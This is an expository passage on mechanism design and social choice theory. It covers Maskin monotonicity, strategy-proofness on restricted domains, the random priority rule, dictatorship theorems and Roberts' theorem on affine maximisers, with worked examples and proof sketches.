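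#### Which domains satisfy the conditions

Klaus and Bochet check a range of domains:

| Rankings in the domain | R1 (monotonic rules are strategy-proof) | R2 (strategy-proof rules are monotonic) |
|---|---|---|
| All strict rankings | Yes | Yes |
| Single-peaked, without ties | Yes | Yes |
| Single-peaked, with every site on one side of the peak above every site on the other | Yes | Yes |
| By distance from a favourite | No | Yes |
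| All single-peaked rankings | Yes | No |
| Single-plateaued | Yes | No |
| On a map, better whenever the location moves straight towards the favourite | No | No |

The third row describes a phone booth on a street that is safe at one end and gets more dangerous towards the other. Each resident most wants the booth outside her own house, but prefers any location on the safer side of her house to any on the more dangerous side.

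When everyone shares the outcome and both conditions hold, a rule is Maskin monotonic if and only if it is strategy-proof. For the domain of all strict rankings, this is the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem of 1977. On that domain, only dictatorial rules have these properties when there are three or more possible outcomes.

### Sites that nobody wants nearby

Residents rank sites for a landfill in the opposite way to sites for a station. Each resident has a worst site, called the dip, and sites get better with distance from it in either direction. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) studies rankings of this kind. Every resident's favourite site is one of the two ends of the road. Earlier work had shown that a strategy-proof rule can choose only from these two sites if it chooses the residents' favourite whenever they all agree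 on one.

Basu Mallik and colleagues let the planner choose a set of sites, such as a shortlist, and require every site in the set to be somebody's favourite. The only possible outcomes are then the left end, both ends, and the right end. Residents who favour the left end rank these outcomes in that order, and those who favour the right end rank them in reverse.

With only these two opposite rankings, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when the outcome never moves left after one resident switches from favouring the left end to favouring the right. If it did, a resident who favours the left end would gain by claiming to favour the right. Otherwise, a false report either leaves the outcome unchanged or moves it away from the end the resident favours. This condition is like Myerson's, which requires that the quantity not fall as the reported value rises.

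Groups can't gain by lying together either. Suppose a group's false reports move the outcome to the right. Any member who favours the left end loses, so if nobody in the group loses, they all favour the right end. But then they can lie only by claiming to favour the left end, which never moves the outcome to the right. With pivotal payments, groups can sometimes gain by lying together.

If the rule treats all residents alike, it has two thresholds, $q_1 \le q_2$. The shortlist contains the right end if at least $q_1$ residents favour it, and the left end if fewer than $q_2$ residents favour the right end. With three residents and thresholds of 1 and 3, the planner picks a single site if everyone agrees and shortlists both otherwise. If the thresholds are equal, the planner always picks a single site.

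Rules can also treat residents differently. For example, the left end could be on the shortlist exactly when Ann favours it, and the right end whenever anyone favours it. None of these results depends on how residents rank the middle sites, as long as every resident's favourite is at an end.

### Changing what others get

When agents receive separate objects, a strategy-proof rule may violate Maskin monotonicity even if nobody is indifferent between any two objects. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) gives an example with three agents and objects $a$, $b$ and $c$. Agent 1 takes her favourite. If she ranks the other two objects in alphabetical order, agent 2 chooses next. Otherwise, agent 3 does.

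Agents 2 and 3 both rank the objects $a$, $b$, $c$.

| Agent 1's ranking | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| $a$, $c$, $b$ | $a$ | $c$ | $b$ |

Nobody can gain by lying, because agent 1 always gets her favourite and the others can't affect the order in which they choose. But agent 1 puts $a$ first in both of her rankings, and the other two agents haven't changed theirs. No other assignment has moved above the first one in anyone's ranking, so Maskin monotonicity requires the rule to keep the first assignment. The one-agent version holds, since agent 1 still gets $a$.

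Economists call such a rule bossy. A rule is non-bossy if no agent can change what others get without changing what she gets herself. When everyone shares the outcome, every rule meets this definition, so Berga and Moreno define bossiness in terms of indifference instead. Even obvious strategy-proofness doesn't prevent bossiness, since an organiser can run this rule by asking agent 1 to choose first and then to say who goes next.

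Klaus and Bochet show that the one-agent version of monotonicity, together with non-bossiness, implies Maskin monotonicity. If the agents' rankings change one at a time, and nothing overtakes what each agent gets, then the one-agent version ensures that the agent whose ranking changes keeps her share. Non-bossiness ensures that everyone else does too, so the whole assignment stays the same after every change. So on a domain that satisfies both R1 and R2, such as all strict rankings of objects, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it satisfies the one-agent version, and Maskin monotonic exactly when it is strategy-proof and non-bossy. For example, serial dictatorship with a fixed order is strategy-proof and non-bossy.

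### Random priority

A fixed order is unfair to whoever chooses last, so random priority runs a serial dictatorship in an order drawn uniformly at random. Basteck adapts Maskin monotonicity to random rules. A random rule is probabilistically monotonic if an assignment never becomes less likely when rankings change without any agent moving another object above the one that the assignment gives her.

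Three agents all rank the objects $a$, $b$, $c$ from best to worst, and agent 1 then moves $c$ above $b$. Each assignment lists the objects received by agents 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Assignment | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| $a$, $c$, $b$ | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| $b$, $a$, $c$ | 1/6 | 0 |
| $b$, $c$, $a$ | 1/6 | 0 |
| $c$, $a$, $b$ | 1/6 | 1/3 |
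| $c$, $b$, $a$ | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The assignments that give agent 1 the object she moved up are now more likely, and those that give her $a$ are as likely as before.

For a random rule, strategy-proofness means that telling the truth maximizes an agent's chance of getting her favourite object, her chance of getting one of her top two, and so on. It restricts only her own chances. When she moves $c$ above $b$, her total chance of getting $c$ must not fall, and her total chance of getting $a$ must stay the same. Probabilistic monotonicity is stronger because it requires this for each assignment separately. Under the bossy rule above, agent 1 gets $a$ with certainty before and after the change, but the probability of the assignment $a$, $b$, $c$ drops from 1 to 0.

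Random priority is probabilistically monotonic because it is an average of serial dictatorships, each of which is Maskin monotonic. Basteck proves that it is the only probabilistically monotonic rule with two further properties:

- It is efficient, meaning that it never picks an assignment if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off.
- It treats equals equally, meaning that if two agents report the same ranking, swapping their objects leads to an assignment that is just as likely.

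To prove this when there are as many objects as agents, suppose another rule with these properties gives some assignment a different probability from random priority. Both rules give inefficient assignments a probability of zero, so this assignment is efficient, and some order of choosing leads to it. Let $z$ be the object left for the last agent in that order. Every other agent prefers her assigned object to $z$, so we can move $z$ to the bottom of her ranking, one swap at a time, without swapping it with her assigned object. By monotonicity, the assignment's probability doesn't change under either rule, so the rules still differ.

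If we can also move $z$ to the bottom of the last agent's ranking while the rules still differ, we do so. If not, Basteck shows that we can fix her ranking so that she gets $z$ in every assignment on which the rules differ, and we set her aside. We then repeat the procedure with another object. In the end, all the agents we haven't set aside have the same ranking, and the assignments on which the rules differ vary only in how they distribute objects among these agents. Equal treatment makes these assignments equally likely under each rule. The other rule would have to make all of them more likely than random priority does, or all of them less likely, and then its probabilities wouldn't add up to one.

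Strategy-proofness can't replace probabilistic monotonicity here. In 2014, Aytek Erdil found a strategy-proof rule with the same two other properties for agents who may prefer getting nothing to getting some of the objects. No agent does worse under it than under random priority, and some do better. In 2024, Basteck and Lars Ehlers found another such rule for agents who can't go without an object, but it improves on random priority only for some sets of rankings. A designer who requires probabilistic monotonicity therefore has to give up these improvements.

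The theorem also explains why several procedures lead to the same lottery. Suppose the organiser hands out the objects at random and lets the agents trade. Each agent points to the owner of her favourite remaining object. Agents who form a cycle trade along it and leave, and the rest start again. For any fixed starting allocation, this procedure is efficient and Maskin monotonic. Averaging over all starting allocations treats equals equally and preserves the other two properties, so the result must be random priority.

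Probabilistic monotonicity is stronger than strategy-proofness only because agents don't care which objects the others get. If every agent strictly ranks all outcomes, and any such ranking is possible, the two conditions are equivalent. Each total in the strategy-proofness condition is then the probability of a single outcome.

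## What monotonicity forces when every preference is allowed

On a larger domain, a rule has to satisfy monotonicity at more types, which makes it easier to prove that a monotone rule is incentive compatible but leaves fewer monotone rules. If agents may have any preferences and there are at least three outcomes, very few rules are monotone. They are essentially the dictatorships when there are no payments, and the rules that maximise a weighted total of the reported values when there are.

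### Dictatorship

A rule is unanimous if it picks an outcome whenever everyone ranks it first, and dictatorial if it always picks the same agent's favourite. When agents may have any strict ranking of three or more outcomes, every unanimous rule that is Maskin monotonic is dictatorial (the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, 1977). Every strategy-proof rule that can reach every outcome is also dictatorial on this domain. This second result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975.

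The second theorem follows from the first because their premises are equivalent. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) states that a rule is monotonic and unanimous if and only if it is strategy-proof and can reach every outcome. We already know that strategy-proofness and Maskin monotonicity coincide when rankings have no ties. Vartiainen (2013), in *Microeconomics I*, shows how unanimity follows. Suppose everyone ranks the park first. The rule can reach the park, so it picks the park for some set of rankings. We can move the park to the top of each of those rankings, then rearrange the outcomes below it to match the rankings we started with. No outcome moves above the park in either step, so by monotonicity the rule still picks it.

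### Finding the dictator

*Social aggregators* (Eliaz, 2004) uses a method of proof that Philip Reny published in 2001, building on an idea of John Geanakoplos. The proof below uses this method for three residents and three projects, starting from a monotonic and unanimous rule.

Everyone starts by ranking the library first, the park second and the pool third, so the rule picks the library. We then raise the pool to the top of Ann's ranking, one place at a time, then Ben's, then Cal's. Everyone now ranks the pool first, so the outcome must have changed along the way. It can't change until the pool overtakes the library in someone's ranking, and it can only change to the pool. If it changed to the park, the rule would still pick the park after we undid the last swap, since nothing would overtake the park, but before that swap it picked the library. Suppose the change happens at Ben's ranking,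 between rows 1 and 2 of this table.

| Row | Ann | Ben | Cal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pool, library, park | Library, pool, park | Library, park, pool | Library |
| 2 | Pool, library, park | Pool, library, park | Library, park, pool | Pool |
| 3 | Pool, park, library | Pool, library, park | Park, library, pool | Pool |
| 4 | Pool, park, library | Library, pool, park | Park, library, pool | Library |
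| 5 | Park, pool, library | Library, park, pool | Park, library, pool | Library |
| 6 | Park, pool, library | Library, park, pool | Park, pool, library | Library |

Monotonicity and unanimity determine the other four outcomes:

- **Row 3.** Ann and Ben still rank the pool first and Cal still ranks it last, so nothing has overtaken it since row 2.
- **Row 4.** Only Ben's order of the library and the pool differs from row 3. If the rule picked the park here, it would pick the park in row 3 too. If it picked the pool, it would pick the pool in row 1 too. That leaves the library.
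- **Row 5.** Nobody has changed how the library compares with either of the other projects.
- **Row 6.** Cal has swapped the library and the pool. The park is impossible, because the rule would then pick it in row 5. The pool is impossible because everyone ranks the park above it. If the rule picked the pool, it would still pick it after Ben moved the park to the top, and then everyone would rank the park first.

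In row 6, the town builds the library although Ann and Cal both rank it last. If we change the rankings but keep the library at the top of Ben's, no other option overtakes it in anyone's ranking. So by monotonicity, the town builds the library whenever Ben ranks it first.

By the same argument, each of the other projects has a resident who can always secure it. If Cal could secure the pool, the rule would have to build both the library and the pool when Ben ranks the library first and Cal ranks the pool first, which it cannot do. So Ben must be the resident who can secure every project, which makes him a dictator. The steps are the same with more residents or projects.

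Nisan instead derives the theorem from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking. To decide how the group ranks the library against the pool, he moves both to the top of everyone's ranking and looks at which one the rule picks. Eliaz derives both theorems from one property: if the group's preference switches from $a$ to $b$, at least one person must have made the same switch.

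### Ways out without payments

The table uses all six rankings of the three projects. If the projects are sites along a road and rankings are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle site last, so two of the six are missing and the proof fails. The median rule is strategy-proof on that domain and has no dictator.

Restricting the allowed preferences doesn't always avoid dictatorship. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999), in *Dictatorial Domains*, prove that dictatorship is also unavoidable on what they call linked domains. Two outcomes are connected if, for each of them, some ranking in the domain puts it first and the other second. A domain is linked if we can list the outcomes so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two before it. A linked domain on three outcomes must contain all six rankings, but one on ten outcomes can contain as few as 34 of the more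 than 3.6 million possible rankings.

A strategy-proof rule can also avoid dictatorship if it only ever picks between two outcomes. For example, majority vote between two fixed projects is strategy-proof, even if residents have opinions about other projects that the rule never picks.

Choosing the dictator at random is fairer and still strategy-proof, but it can be wasteful. In an example from Vartiainen, each of three agents has a favourite that is worth 50 to her, 10 to one other agent and 0 to the third. A fourth outcome is worth 40 to everyone. A random dictator never picks it, so each agent gets only 20 on average.

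Settling for Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies doesn't help a planner who needs every equilibrium to lead to the outcome that the rule picks, since Maskin monotonicity is necessary for that too. But Vartiainen describes a 1991 result of Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen which suggests that a slight change to the rule can remove the difficulty. Suppose the planner picks an outcome at random with some tiny probability and otherwise follows the rule. Every outcome then has some chance of being picked, so whenever someone's ranking changes, some other lottery overtakes the chosen one in that person's ranking, and monotonicity no longer restricts the rule. With three or more agents, the planner can therefore get as close as she likes to almost any rule.

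### Weighted totals

Payments allow more than dictatorship, since the pivotal mechanism is truthful for any values. The rules that remain are variations on it. An affine maximiser gives each agent $i$ a weight $\gamma_i \ge 0$, not all zero, gives each outcome $a$ a constant $C(a)$, and picks the outcome with the largest

$$C(a) + \sum_i \gamma_i v_i(a).$$

Suppose the town counts Ben's values twice and deducts 9 from the pool because it is expensive to run.

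| | Library | Pool | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben's value | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Cal's value | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Constant | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 30 | 36 | 32 |
| Total without Ben | 30 | −4 | 16 |
| Ben's price | 0 | 17 | 7 |

With equal weights and no constants, the library would win with 30, but here the town builds the pool. Ben's payment is the loss his report causes in the rest of the total, 30 − (−4) = 34, divided by his weight of 2. He pays 17 for a pool worth 20 to him, a gain of 3. The park would have left him with a gain of only 1.

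We divide by the weight because each dollar that Ben reports adds 2 to the total. Twice his utility then equals the weighted total minus an amount he can't influence, so he wants the town to maximise that total. Ann and Cal pay nothing, because the pool would win without either of them.

If only one agent has a positive weight, she chooses an outcome from a fixed price list, and the other agents' preferences don't affect the choice. This is the counterpart of dictatorship in a setting with payments.

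### Roberts' theorem

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every implementable rule is an affine maximiser under certain assumptions. Utility is quasi-linear, there are finitely many outcomes but at least three, and the rule can select any of them without using lotteries. Each agent's value for each outcome can be any real number, whatever her other values are. Conversely, every affine maximiser has truthful payments, as long as agents with zero weight can't influence how the rule breaks ties.

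Roberts' proof goes through a condition called positive association of differences. Suppose the rule picks $a$ when the agents report $v$, and they then change their reports to $v'$ so that

$$v_i'(a) - v_i(a) \;>\; v_i'(b) - v_i(b) \qquad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every outcome } b \ne a.$$

The rule must then still pick $a$. In words, a chosen outcome stays chosen if, for everyone, its value rises by more than any other outcome's value does.

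Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, call Roberts' own proof "somewhat 'magical'". One can argue more simply by comparing two outcomes at a time. For outcomes $a$ and $b$, the list of differences records how much more each agent values $a$ than $b$.

The rule can't pick $a$ at one profile and $b$ at another where every difference is larger. If it did, we could build a third profile whose differences lie in between and at which all other outcomes are worth very little. The rule would have to pick $a$ there, because $a$ would have gained the most for everyone compared with the first profile, but it would also have to pick $b$, which would have gained the most compared with the second. Apart from borderline cases, each list of differences therefore determines which of the two outcomes beats the other.

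With a third outcome, we can chain these comparisons. If $a$ beats $b$ at one list and $b$ beats $c$ at another, then $a$ beats $c$ at the sum of the two lists. In a profile that has both lists of differences and where every other outcome is worth very little, the rule can pick neither $b$ nor $c$, so it picks $a$.

Some outcomes may win even when everyone is indifferent, and the constants $C(a)$ remove this advantage. Chaining then shows that the same lists of differences win for every pair of outcomes, and that the average of two winning lists can't lose. If it did, its negative would win, and adding that negative twice to the two winning lists would give a win at a difference of zero for everyone, which the constants rule out. So the winning lists form a convex set, and so do the losing lists, which are their negatives. The border between two such sets has to be flat, so a weighted sum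 of the differences decides which outcome wins. The weights aren't negative, because larger differences never turn a win into a loss.

Majority voting shows what goes wrong if the border isn't flat. These differences come from three residents who each value the projects at 2, 1 and 0, but in different orders:

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library minus pool | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Pool minus park | 1 | 1 | −2 |
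| Park minus library | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the three residents favour the first project in every row, yet the rows sum to zero. Whatever the town built, a majority would prefer something else, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785. Two projects alone cannot form such a chain, and majority voting between them is truthful although it is not an affine maximiser.

### How the two conditions compare

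Weak monotonicity implies positive association of differences. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove this by starting from reports that lead to outcome $a$ and changing them one agent at a time. Each change increases $a$'s advantage over every other outcome for the agent whose report changes. If the outcome moved from $a$ to some $b$, it would do so even though $b$'s advantage over $a$ had fallen for that agent, which weak monotonicity forbids.

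The strict inequality in Roberts' condition is important. In the earlier example, two agents both get a service when each values it at 9, and both lose it when each values it at 11. The first agent's value for "both are served" rises by 2, but so does her value for "only I am served", so the gain isn't strictly the largest and the condition doesn't apply. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a stronger version that allows equal gains. The mechanism in the example is truthful but would violate this version, so the stronger version is not necessary for incentive compatibility.

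The converse fails even with one agent. Take the buyer who gets nothing if she values both the first and the third of three units at 0, and gets all three otherwise. No payments make this rule truthful, and it isn't weakly monotone. But it satisfies positive association of differences:

- If she gets nothing, the condition would apply only if nothing gained more than one unit did. Nothing is always worth 0, and one unit is already worth 0 to her, so its value can't fall.
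- If she gets three units, the condition applies only if three gain more than two, which means that her value for the third unit has risen. It is then above 0, and she still gets all three.

The example depends on counting one unit and two units as outcomes, even though the rule never picks them. If we compared only zero units and three units, the rule would fail the condition too.

In auctions with several buyers, the gap is much wider. Suppose Ann gets an apple and Ben gets a pear. Another possible allocation gives Ann the apple and leaves the pear unsold. Ann cares only about what she receives, so her value for the first allocation can never rise by more than her value for the second. The premise of the condition never holds for both buyers, and Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that every auction rule satisfies it. That includes a rule that gives each item to the lowest bidder, which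 no payments can make truthful. (The seller must be able to keep an item. If two buyers have to share everything, any other allocation changes what both of them get.)

### More truthful rules on smaller domains

Roberts' premises exclude auctions of this kind because they require that Ann might care whether Ben or Cal gets the pear, and that she might value two fruits less than one. Without such types, truthful rules need not be affine maximisers.

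For example, suppose a seller has one item and three bidders. She squares Ann's bid, leaves the other bids unchanged, and gives the item to the bidder with the highest score. Raising a bid never turns a win into a loss, so charging the winner the critical value makes the rule truthful. If Cal bids nothing, Ann wins by bidding more than 3 when Ben bids 9, more than 5 when he bids 25 and more than 7 when he bids 49. Under an affine maximiser, her threshold would rise by the same amount for each extra dollar of Ben's bid, so this rule isn't one. It isn't dictatorial either, since any of the three can win.

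In general, truthfulness requires only that the outcome be each agent's best choice at her own prices. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that Chung and Ely called this pseudo-efficiency in 2002. For each agent, the outcome maximises her value plus some function of the outcome and the others' reports. Under an affine maximiser, all these functions come from one weighted total. On a smaller domain, they need not.

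Weak monotonicity alone therefore doesn't lead to Roberts' conclusion in auctions, but Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan found in 2003 that it nearly does when combined with independence of irrelevant alternatives. This property requires that if the rule picks $a$ for one profile of reports and $b$ for another, at least one agent's difference in value between $a$ and $b$ must differ between the two profiles.

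The following truthful auction violates this condition. Cal always gets a pear for free, and Ann, Ben and Dana bid for an apple. The highest bidder wins it, except that the seller doubles Ann's bid if Cal values the pear at more than 10. If Ann bids 6, Ben 10 and Dana nothing, then raising Cal's value for the pear from 5 to 15 moves the apple from Ben to Ann, even though nobody's difference in value between these two allocations has changed. Cal has no reason to lie because his report affects only what others get, and the others have no reason to lie because the thresholds they must beat don't depend on their own bids. An affine maximiser can't behave like this, since Cal's value for the pear adds the same amount to the totals for both allocations.

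With the added property and some technical conditions, truthful rules for auctions of several different goods are affine maximisers when the bidders' values are large enough. The result assumes that bidders might want any combination of goods, so it doesn't cover the squared bids in the sale of a single item. An affine maximiser is little help to a designer who gave up on maximising total value because it was too hard to compute, since a weighted total is generally no easier to maximise.
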